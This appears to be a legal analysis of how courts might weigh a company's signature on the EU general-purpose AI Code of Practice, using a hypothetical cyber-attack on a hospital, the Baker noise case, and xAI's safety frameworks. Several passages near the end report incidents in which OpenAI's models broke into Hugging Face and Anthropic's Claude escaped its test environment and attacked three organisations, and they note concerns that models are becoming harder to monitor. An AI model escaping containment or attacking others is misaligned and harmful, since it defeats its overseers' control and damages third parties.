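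Formally, neither the opinion nor the guidelines bind any court. Opinions have no binding force under the EU treaties. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that the guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act and are not legally binding. The *Dansk Rørindustri* principle constrains the Commission, but it does not oblige the EU's judges to accept the Commission's reading of Article 55.

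National judges in the EU should not ignore these documents, though. In *Grimaldi* (1989), the Court of Justice held that national courts must take Commission recommendations into consideration when these help to interpret national or EU law. The case was not about opinions on codes of practice, but a judge would probably treat the adequacy opinion similarly.

In any court, the opinion would help the company only if the hospital argued that the Code's measures were too weak to satisfy Article 55. The company could then answer that the Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Board had considered that question and disagreed. The opinion would not help against a claim that the company had failed to carry out the measures or had set its own risk limits too loosely. No official body has certified that any signatory complies with the Act as a result of signing the Code.

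### Standards that would replace the Code

A provider can rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard comes out, but that could take years. Article 40(2) provides for the Commission to request standards on the duties of general-purpose model providers (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). In November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission was holding off on this work because it wanted to test the Code first, and that companies might not have legal certainty until at least 2030.

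The standards now being written are for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes AI used in recruitment and medical devices. The Commission asked two of the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, cybersecurity and human oversight. Their joint committee on AI was set up in June 2021, and the work is badly behind schedule. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The Commission must then review the standards before it can list them in the Official Journal. The delay was one reason the July 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The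 amendment also requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", but again only for high-risk systems.

Standards for the most capable general-purpose models would probably be harder to write. Bisconti and Galisai describe the problems for AI in general: a model can give different answers to the same input, evaluation methods are immature, and developers update their models so often that a test at launch soon goes out of date. Common specifications are not a quick alternative, because the Commission can adopt them only after it has asked for a standard and not received a suitable one.

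For the next few years, a company in court over its general-purpose model is unlikely to have a presumption of conformity, whether it signed the whole Code, one chapter or nothing. If a standard is published, the date of the events in dispute will matter, because a signatory could no longer rely on the Code under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) for what it did after publication. It would have to meet the standard or show in some other way that its methods were adequate.

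## How far should a full signature help a company, or hurt it?

A company that signed the whole Code could show a judge three things: its signature, the documents the Code asks for, and evidence that it did what they say. Suppose the company in the hospital case signed in July 2025, sent the AI Office its Safety and Security Framework that autumn, and later wrote a Model Report on the model the criminals used. Its lawyers will probably present all this as a single fact, that the company follows the Code. The judge should consider the three things separately, because they differ a lot in how much they reveal about the company's procedures.

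The signature itself is the least informative evidence of a company's care, because a company could fill in the AI Office's form whether its testing was excellent or almost nonexistent. Most of the large Western developers signed, so a signature does little to distinguish careful developers from the rest.

The documents are better evidence than the signature. It is hard to test a model against limits that nobody has written down, so a company without a Framework probably has worse procedures than a company with one. The company also sent the documents to a regulator that could question it about them, which makes them harder to dismiss as something its lawyers put together after the attack. But a manager might have released a model that failed a cyber-attack test even though the Framework required the manager to halt the release.

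To decide whether a company took reasonable care, the court has to judge what it did, such as whether it ran a test, read the results and delayed a launch. Once the judge knows this, the signature adds almost nothing to the question of whether the company did enough, because signing doesn't improve the tests it ran or make up for those it didn't. The signature carries some weight only when there is little evidence of what the company did, and a signatory has little excuse for that. Measure 10.1 commits it to keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessments, so that it can prove to the AI Office that it adhered to the safety chapter.

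### An audit role that nobody performs

Measure 8.1 of the *Code of Practice* (2025), an organisational measure, is a good test of these distinctions. It commits signatories to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk and gives examples of who might hold them.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising the company's risk processes | A committee of the board |
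| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk processes, checking them and carrying out risk assessments | A chief risk officer who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Reporting to the board on whether the processes are adequate | A chief audit executive, backed by an internal audit team |

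*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) defines assurance as providing evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls work. Internal auditors report directly to the board, so the managers whose work they check cannot filter the findings.

Suppose the company matches the Code on paper, and its Framework makes a chief audit executive responsible for assurance. She left in January 2026, and the company did not replace her. Nobody has audited anything since, and the board relies on slides from the chief risk officer.

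A judge deciding whether a signatory has fulfilled Measure 8.1 could borrow the method of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, though the report does not bind a court. The report analyses how to interpret this part of the Code and includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. It uses the three usual methods of EU legal interpretation, which look at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have a practical effect.

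The wording of Measure 8.1, the surrounding text and the purpose of the role all count against a company that leaves its assurance post vacant. The Code treats the measure as fulfilled if a company meets a list of conditions, which creates a small presumption of compliance with the measure but not with the AI Act. For assurance, the company must have given the job to a "relevant party", and its internal assurance activities must be "appropriate". If the post is vacant, there is no such party and there are no activities that could be appropriate. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, which assumes that those people exist. The role is meant to let the board find out whether the other safeguards work, and the board cannot do so this way if the post is vacant.

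The company's best textual argument is that the Code says internal auditors should share the responsibilities only "if available". That probably lets a company without an audit team give the task to someone else, but it does not let the company leave the task undone. Proportionality would help a small firm more, since the Code allows its board to assess the risk processes itself from time to time.

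Failing to meet the listed conditions does not prove a breach of the measure either. The company could show that it got the same result in another way, for instance by having an outside auditor report to the board. In this example it took no such step, so it has a signature and a matching document but has not adhered to the measure.

The hospital would still have to connect the vacancy to the attack. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. If the criminals got through because the company's misuse monitoring had stopped working unnoticed, an audit of the surrounding systems might well have caught the failure, since such audits test whether monitoring works in live use. If the cause was a dangerous ability that no known test could detect, a fully staffed audit department might have made no difference. The vacancy would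 then still breach the Code, but it would be almost irrelevant to the hospital's claim.

The company might also argue that its rivals were no better. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in late 2025 that assurance at AI developers covered company-wide governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks. The argument is reasonable for 2025 but less persuasive by late 2026, when the measure had been public for more than a year and the Commission had published a checklist for it. Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the gap, because published ratings such as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) check whether a framework includes an audit role, and the company's does.

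### When can a company rely on an official code?

The strongest authority for giving a signatory credit is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a case from the knitting industry. Mrs Baker had worked for 18 years in a Nottinghamshire factory at a noise level of about 85 decibels, and had lost some of her hearing. Her employer had kept within the limit in a 1972 Department of Employment code of practice, which was 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, about three times the sound energy of 85 decibels.

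The court held, by three votes to two, that the employer had not been negligent. The majority considered the code official and clear guidance that a reasonable employer could rely on until the late 1980s, even though the underlying statistics suggested that some workers would suffer harm below the limit. Employers could no longer safely rely on the code from 1988, when they generally learned of a European proposal for a lower limit. The court allowed them two more years to put protection in place, so the average employer was not liable before 1990.

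The dissenting judges, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, thought employers should have realised by the late 1970s that some workers were at risk, and could have given them ear protection at a reasonable cost. A company that cites *Baker* is therefore relying on a close decision, although it remains UK law.

*Baker* would help the company in the hospital case if it had carried out the Code's measures. It could argue that independent experts had written them, that the Commission had found them adequate, and that a reasonable developer was entitled to follow them. However, the 1972 code had no signatories, and the employers' defence succeeded because they had kept the noise down. The case therefore supports giving credit for adherence but not for a signature alone. A company that refused to sign could also use *Baker* if it had carried out the same measures.

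*Baker* has limits as a guide. An English court would first have to decide whether the company owed the hospital a duty of care, because English law seldom holds one party liable for harm that criminals deliberately do to another. The 1972 code was also British government guidance, unlike the EU's Code. And it gave employers a figure of 90 decibels, so they could measure the noise and know whether they were within it, whereas a developer that has promised "appropriate" safeguards cannot be nearly so sure. *Baker* should therefore protect a company better on the Code's specific measures, such as who must test a model and by when, than on the vague ones.

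The case is also a warning to companies that know more than the people who wrote a code. Two of the employers, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, knew by the start of 1983 that some workers would suffer damage from noise between 85 and 90 decibels. The majority held that they were potentially liable from the start of 1985, five years before everyone else. They had greater resources and had done more research, according to the Law Gazette's *Health and safety at work*, and their own appreciation of the risk was enough to make them liable. The judges applied a test from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), under which an employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than the average precautions.

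Every leading AI developer is in a similar position to Courtaulds. It runs private tests on its own models, sees how customers use them, and often knows about a dangerous ability months before the public does. If its internal tests had shown that a model could plan an attack on a hospital network with hardly any help, having completed the steps in the Code would be a weak defence. Signatories are also expected under the Code to act on what they learn. Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its Model Report if a serious incident or near miss undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

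### The broken promise

To win a negligence claim, the hospital has to show that the company knew or should have known about the danger and could have taken a reasonable precaution. The signature would make both easier to prove, because the company promised to assess the risk of large-scale cyber-attacks and to have outsiders test for it. If it skipped the outside tests, it can hardly argue that nobody foresaw such an attack or that outside testing was impractical.

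This argument is strong, but it has limits, because a promise can go beyond what reasonable care requires. Suppose a company promised ten weeks of outside testing when reasonable care required only six. If it did eight, it broke its promise but was still careful. Many American courts admit a company's breach of its own safety rules as some evidence of negligence, but don't let those rules set the legal standard. One reason they give is that companies would write weaker rules if they did.

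The signature is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because anyone can read the Code. Meta publicly criticised it, so Meta would struggle to claim that it had never heard of outside testing for cyber-attacks. But a signatory has also admitted that the measure was feasible and sensible for a company like itself, while a company that refused to sign can still argue that it was neither.

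A signatory that does everything it promised will also create evidence against itself. If its model helped to cause a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, it must send the AI Office an initial report within two days of learning of the model's involvement. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. The final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must analyze the root causes and any safeguards that failed. The company must keep the records for at least five years. In England or the United States, the hospital's lawyers would ask for that report as soon as they could.

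Such a report may be the best evidence available of what went wrong, and the hospital should have it. But it is also a sign that the company investigates its failures, so a judge should not treat a frank report as worse than no report at all.

### Broken codes in consumer and data protection law

EU law already penalises some broken promises of this kind. Under Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC), a business can mislead consumers by breaking a commitment in a code of conduct that it has agreed to be bound by. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the business must have indicated in its dealings with consumers that the code binds it. The breach must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made.

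Only some of the AI Code's commitments would pass this test. The deadlines for sending reports are firm, and an authority could verify whether a company met them. "Promoting a healthy risk culture" is closer to an aspiration. The assurance role falls in between, since it is easy to check whether anyone holds the post but harder to decide whether their work was appropriate.

A company might object that it had never undertaken to be bound, because the Commission described signing as a signal of "intent to adhere". The Commission's FAQ weakens that objection because it requires the signatory's form to come from someone with authority "to bind the provider" to the Code. The more serious obstacle is that the company must have advertised its commitment to consumers. An entry on the Commission's list of signatories would probably not count, but a statement to customers on the company's website that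 it follows the Code might.

The hospital could not use this rule, because it is not a consumer. A subscriber who chose a chatbot for its advertised adherence to the Code could use it, and since a 2019 reform the directive has required member states to give consumers access to remedies that include compensation. She would still have to show that the Code's commitments matter to the average customer choosing a chatbot, which seems doubtful for most of the safety chapter. The directive also bans any false claim to be a signatory of a code. A company that withdrew from the AI Code but left the claim on its website would violate this ban even if the claim influenced no customers.

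In data protection law, a code of conduct can count for or against a company. Under Article 83(2)(j) of the GDPR, authorities must consider whether a company adhered to an approved code when they decide whether to fine it and how much. Adherence can help the company, but guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 note that failing to follow such a code could also reveal negligence or intent. Later guidelines on calculating fines allow authorities to treat that failure as an aggravating factor where it is directly relevant to the case.

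The approach transfers fairly well to the AI Act. A broken commitment would help the Commission prove that a breach was negligent, and would also be among the commitments it considers under Article 101. One important difference is that the AI Code has no monitoring body apart from the AI Office. A GDPR code for private companies has an accredited body that monitors its members and can suspend them, so an outsider has at least had the job of checking whether they adhere to it.

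### Would punishing signatories stop companies from signing?

Suppose a signatory carries out 38 of the Code's 40 measures, and a company of the same size that refused to sign carries out 20. If a court treats the signatory's two missing measures as broken promises and has no promises to hold against the other company, the more careful company may fare worse in court. Lawyers would soon advise their clients not to sign, and companies that had already signed could withdraw.

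A court could sensibly follow the Commission's example and assume good faith about gaps that remained just after a company signed. If a company signed in July 2025 and its security was still incomplete that September, holding the signature against it would punish it for signing early.

The Commission justified the allowance on the ground that the Code was new, so it covers only the time a company needs to get measures working. It does not excuse a company that had no plan to implement them, or that told the AI Office it had done so when it had not. The allowance is also temporary. In *Baker*, the Supreme Court gave ordinary employers two years to introduce hearing protection, while the Court of Appeal would have allowed six to nine months. The appropriate period depends on the measure, since rebuilding a data centre's security takes much longer than hiring an auditor. A company that left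 its assurance post empty from January to November 2026 cannot excuse the delay by saying the Code was new.

The main answer to the deterrence problem is to hold every company to the same standard of care. A court should ask what a reasonable developer would have done and compare that with what the company did, whether or not it signed. It can use the signature as evidence that the company knew about a risk and thought a precaution workable, as it would use an internal email to the same effect. It should not add a penalty for breaking the promise. Under this approach, the company with 38 measures is in a better position than the company with 20, unless the harm came from one of the two measures it missed.

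Consumer law is an exception, because a company that refused to sign cannot mislead customers about a code it never joined. This seems fair, since the wrong is the advertising, and a signatory can avoid it by keeping its promises or not advertising them.

### The signatories' record so far

There is little public evidence of whether full signatories do what they promised. On 31 July, two days before the Commission could start to impose fines, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Earlier that month, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A company's description of its own work shows what it claimed at a particular date, but a court would have to compare it with the company's test records to learn more.

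Until August 2026 the AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, concluded that the AI Office expects companies to have prepared by then, either by signing the Code or by complying with its three chapters in another way.

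These questions became more pressing that summer after incidents involving two full signatories. Besides the OpenAI breach, there was Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

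In October the AI Office sent both companies requests about the incidents, covering security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. This is useful to a court because the regulator had promised signatories increased trust, yet did not accept their own account of a serious incident as enough. But dissatisfaction with some documents falls well short of a finding of breach.

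In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

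*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because the Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code may reach further than the Act here, because signatories promised to track and report serious incidents along the "entire model lifecycle", which includes development. A judge could therefore find that a company broke the Code but not the Act.

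The incidents do not by themselves prove that either company failed to adhere to the Code. A model can escape from a test despite sensible precautions, and following the Code does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Both companies also disclosed their incidents themselves, and a developer that looks less carefully or discloses less would have a cleaner public record. The files behind each incident would be better evidence, including records of what the risk assessment had assumed about the test environment, whether anyone had checked that assumption, and whether the company reported the breach within five days.

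So far, the companies hold most of those files. In an open letter to EU leaders summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results. Until it does, a judge who hears that a signatory has satisfied the AI Office should ask what the office checked. If it only read the company's reports, the hospital's experts will need to see the test logs.

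## How should a court treat a company that signed only the safety chapter?

If the company in the hospital case had signed only the safety and security chapter, as xAI did, it would make no difference to most of the hospital's claim, which is about testing and safeguards that the chapter covers. The judge could therefore treat the company like a full signatory, giving the signature itself little weight and looking at what the company did.

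The European Commission takes a similar approach. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of the Code only "in that respect". According to the official list of signatories, xAI must prove that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties by "alternative adequate means". If the AI Office examines xAI's testing for cyber-attacks, xAI should get the same increased trust as Google. If it asks what data xAI used to train its Grok models, xAI has to justify its own method, just as a company that signed nothing would.

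The rule governs only the Commission's enforcement, but a court could sensibly treat the chapters separately too. If an author sues xAI over training data, xAI's signature on the safety chapter should help neither side. The hospital should likewise gain nothing from xAI's decision not to sign the copyright chapter, because a company's views on web crawlers are almost no evidence of how it tests for dangerous abilities.

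### Do the chapters really separate?

The copyright chapter is easy to separate from the safety chapter, but the transparency chapter is harder to separate because the drafters split the Act's documentation duties between it and the safety chapter. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), archived by AGORA, covers the records that every provider must keep and leaves the extra records for models with systemic risk to Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter.

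By signing the safety chapter, xAI therefore promised to keep detailed descriptions of each such model's architecture, how the model fits into larger AI systems, its evaluations and its safeguards. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 53(1)(a) as part of the legal basis for this promise. That article sets out one of the transparency duties that xAI is supposed to prove it meets by other means, so the safety and transparency duties overlap a little more than the Commission's division suggests.

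Other safety measures need similar information. A Model Report must describe the training method and data and include the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. Evaluators need the model's specification, past test results and relevant training data. A company that had none of the information in the transparency chapter's documentation form could hardly write the report or inform its evaluators properly.

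xAI did leave out some real commitments. It did not promise to answer requests from firms that build on its models within 14 days, or to control the quality of its documentation and protect it from unintended alteration. The second omission could matter in a trial, where the parties may argue about whether a record is genuine. The safety chapter requires version numbers and changelogs for Frameworks and Model Reports, but it has no general rule of this kind.

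The AI Office itself loses less information when a company signs only the safety chapter. Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, it receives a provider's transparency information only on request, whereas a signatory to the safety chapter must submit its Model Reports without being asked.

Sometimes one failure will fall under both the safety and transparency chapters. Suppose the criminals reached the model through a customer service chatbot that another firm had built on it. The developer knew that its filter against cyber-attack requests stopped working in products like this, but did not fix the filter or warn the firm. The judge should start with the safety chapter, which the developer signed. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that suit the way a company releases and distributes its model, so the developer broke a safety promise, and opting out of the transparency chapter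 does not excuse that.

If the developer's only failure had been answering the firm's questions late, it would have broken no promise. But Article 53 still requires it to give such firms the information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits, and an EU court could find a breach of that duty without mentioning the Code. Either way, the judge should count each failure once, even if the hospital's lawyers describe a missing warning as a failure of both safety and transparency.

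### Seriousness or convenience?

xAI's choice could be evidence that it takes safety seriously. It accepted 32 of the Code's 40 measures, including the ones that call for the most staff, testing and outside scrutiny. It also had a ready excuse to sign nothing, since it objected publicly to other parts of the Code and the Act.

A less flattering explanation is that xAI signed only the chapter that suited it. AI developers had been asking the Commission to let them choose parts of the Code, and many in the creative industries feared that companies would use this to avoid the copyright chapter, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Provides Guidelines for Complying With AI Act* (2025). The safety chapter may also have been less of a burden than it looks, because signatories set most of their own risk limits and the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year. But a promise about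 copyright would have immediately helped rightsholders who wanted to sue.

Convenience better explains why xAI did not sign the copyright chapter than why it did not sign the transparency chapter. Most of the transparency chapter restates duties that xAI has anyway, and the safety chapter requires much of the same information. Not signing the transparency chapter seems to have spared xAI little beyond some deadlines.

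The best evidence of whether xAI took the safety chapter seriously would be its internal papers from July 2025. If managers approved new staff and tests because of the chapter, they were probably serious about it. If they signed because they thought nothing would have to change, the signature is nearly worthless as evidence of care, although the company might already have had good procedures. A court could also look at what xAI did when following the chapter would hurt its business, for instance whether it delayed a launch to give outside evaluators enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

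xAI's handling of the other two chapters' subject matter would help too. A company with a thorough copyright policy of its own may simply have disagreed with the Code's version. If it had no policy at all, its stated objections would look like a pretext.

Whatever the motive, a company that signed for convenience and then tested its models properly was still careful.

### The safety framework since August 2025

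The public can follow part of xAI's conduct through three versions of its safety framework. xAI (2025) published a *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August, 20 days after announcing that it would sign. The framework covered two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. It had no category for large-scale manipulation, which signatories must always assess.

This version set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit was very loose, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. The version set no numerical limit for cyber-attacks. For those, xAI relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, because outside assessments had found the models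 less capable of cyber-attacks than a human professional.

By the end of December, xAI (2025) had renamed the document and declared that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI. The new version kept both numerical limits. The August version had focused on events with more than 100 deaths, but the new one adopted California's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The stricter definition therefore came from California law, not from the Code.

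The third version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, clearly draws on the Code. xAI (2026) cites the safety chapter, borrows much of its wording and adopts its four main risks. The company sets a goal of protecting its models from thieves, including state-sponsored ones, whereas in the August version it claimed protection only against a "motivated non-state actor". It also promises to release a model only if the risks are acceptable.

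But the numerical limits are gone, and xAI refers to "risk tiers" without defining any, although the Code requires tiers to be measurable. It lists manipulation among its four main risks but describes specific measures only for the other three. It does not commit to using independent outside evaluators. It promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, but the Code requires one before each model goes on the market. A company can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

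These gaps do not prove that xAI is breaking the Code, because the Code lets companies publish a summary of their Framework with sensitive parts removed. The AI Office is entitled to the full text. A judge should order xAI to produce the full text too, along with the changelog, which must explain how and why xAI made each update. If xAI dropped the 1-in-20 limit because a new model could not meet it, the changelog or the emails behind it could be very damaging. If xAI replaced the limit with stricter tiers that it keeps confidential, the same records would help its defence.

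The June version would also help the hospital prove foreseeability. In it, xAI writes that frontier models can already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in planning and carrying out cyber-attacks. After publishing that, xAI could hardly claim that an attack like the one on the hospital was unforeseeable.

Outside assessments give a court little help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. This criticism applies to full signatories, xAI and Meta alike, so it doesn't show whether signing one chapter made xAI better or worse. The index is also a general rating, and nobody appears to have published a test of xAI's framework against the Code.

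### Grok's sexualised images

The most serious public test of xAI's safeguards came five months after it signed. Users of X, the social network that shares an owner with xAI, asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it did. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 of Grok's images from the week up to 1 January 2026. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18, though not always undressed. Simple requests worked, so users did not have to trick the system.

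Regulators reacted quickly, but under other laws. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and California's attorney general followed on 14 January. In between, Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. The European Commission used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the case would determine whether X had met its obligations under that law, according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. The investigation was still open in early December, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

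EU legislators went further and banned AI tools that create such images. They agreed in May to put the ban in the AI Act itself (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026), and it took effect in December.

No authority appears to have invoked the Code against xAI. AI Forensics asked the AI Office in January to investigate whether xAI was keeping its commitments, but the AI Office could not yet impose fines, and the Commission could use a binding law, the Digital Services Act, against X. According to Constantin, the AI Office inquiries reported since August concern OpenAI and Anthropic. A court should therefore not treat the lack of action under the Code as a sign that xAI kept its commitments.

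It is less clear than AI Forensics suggests that xAI broke the Code. Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images appear in Appendix 1.1, among examples that a company must draw on when it lists possible risks. AI Forensics places them in Appendix 1.4, which contains the four risks that signatories must always assess. For risks on its own list, the company decides which are systemic, and one condition is that the risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. xAI could argue that this condition is not met because much simpler software can undress people in photographs. It would also matter whether the model that made the images carries systemic risk, because the safety chapter covers only models that do.

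xAI's argument would be stronger if it had a record of considering the risk and rejecting it. The June 2026 framework mentions neither kind of image, six months after the scandal, although signatories must take serious incidents into account when they identify risks. X has a similar gap in its paperwork. Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act had assessed Grok.

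Most of this is weak evidence for the hospital against xAI, because the case is about cyber-attacks and a company that is careless about images may still be careful about hacking. An exception is the report, cited by Vergnolle, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Measure 8.2 requires enough staff to manage systemic risks, and a shortage on that scale would probably have weakened the cyber safeguards too.

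The speed of the repair would matter more to a victim of the images. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January. This suggests that an effective precaution had been available all along. In American federal courts, a claimant cannot use a later repair to prove negligence, but can use it to show that the precaution was feasible if the company disputes this. The repair was also still incomplete months after xAI learned of the problem. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's own website.

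### Who is bound now that xAI belongs to SpaceX?

xAI became part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, in February 2026. The Commission's September list still named xAI, and the June framework came from "xAI LLC".

A signature binds the legal entity that gave it. If SpaceX simply owns that entity, SpaceX itself is not bound. If the entity merged into another company, the surviving company would normally inherit its commitments. A buyer that acquired only the models and the staff would normally be bound only if it accepted the commitments itself. The court would need the signed form and the deal documents to know which of these happened.

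The Act's duties are easier to trace, because they fall on whoever develops the model and places it on the market. If SpaceX released Grok under its own name, it would have the Article 55 duties but, on a strict view, would not be a signatory. The Commission might still treat xAI's signature as covering the model if the same staff were following the same Framework. The Commission and SpaceX could also disagree about whether SpaceX's revenue counts toward the maximum fine. Competition law generally treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as one business for that calculation, but Article 101 of the Act refers only to the provider's turnover.

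The change of owner matters less if the court uses the signature as evidence of what the company knew, because that knowledge stays with the staff and the files. SpaceX's own knowledge is also on record. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) reports that the company's May 2026 filing for a stock market listing disclosed a wide range of legal and regulatory risks around Grok. The takeover does make the signature weaker evidence of the attitudes of the people now in charge. The June framework is better evidence of those attitudes, because xAI issued it after the takeover and built it around the safety chapter.

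### What if a signatory withdraws?

A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, but it keeps all its duties under the Act and must then show compliance in another way.

The date of the harm should decide how a court treats the signature. If xAI withdrew the week after the attack on the hospital, it would still have been a signatory when it tested and released the model, and the judge should assess its conduct on that basis. If it had withdrawn a year before the attack, it would have broken no promise by dropping the outside tests. But it would still have known about the risk and would once have accepted that such tests were workable, so it would need a good explanation for why they no longer were.

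A court should give little weight to a company's withdrawal from the Code unless the timing is suspicious. Companies may leave because the Code has changed, because a new owner dislikes voluntary commitments, or because they have found a better method. A judge who treated every withdrawal as an admission of wrongdoing would give companies another reason never to sign. But if xAI withdrew days after a model failed its cyber-attack tests and then released that model, the release would be the main evidence against it. The withdrawal would suggest that managers knew the release broke the rules they had accepted.

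A company that leaves the Code could also claim that it no longer has to keep the required records, such as five years of incident documents. The Commission's FAQ does not settle this. In England and the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant documents anyway, and a court can penalise it for destroying them.

A company's commitment can also become outdated without the company withdrawing. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. A company that declined would have signed only the 2025 text. Its lawyers could still show that it followed that text, but if the new version added a test that would have caught the problem, a judge could ask why the company declined to sign that version.

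## What must a company that refused to sign show instead?

Suppose the company in the hospital case refused to sign any chapter, as Meta did. It would still have the same duties under the AI Act as a signatory, but it would have to show the Commission that it met them by "alternative adequate means", a phrase the Act does not define. If it did everything the Commission has said it expects from such companies, it would have documents that a judge could examine in much the same way as a signatory's Framework and Model Reports.

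### The report to the AI Office

In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued eight days after the Code came out, the European Commission asks a provider that does not adhere to the Code to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance with the Act. It suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. Under the guidelines, the provider files the report on EU SEND, the platform that signatories use for their Frameworks and Model Reports.

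The company can support its report with other evidence, such as an independent certificate for its information security. This would probably help, because the AI Office may consider whether a provider has implemented relevant technical standards. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would not exempt the company from these requirements, because the open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

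After filing, the company should expect more questions than a signatory. The European Commission warns that it may ask such companies more often for information and for access to test their models, at any point in a model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

A judge should not treat many requests for information as a sign that the regulator suspected the company of something. The Commission had announced in advance that companies outside the Code might get more of them, so a careful company could receive as many as a careless one. The company's answers are much better evidence than the number of requests. If the AI Office used its access to run its own tests on the model, the results would be better evidence than the company's report, whichever side they helped.

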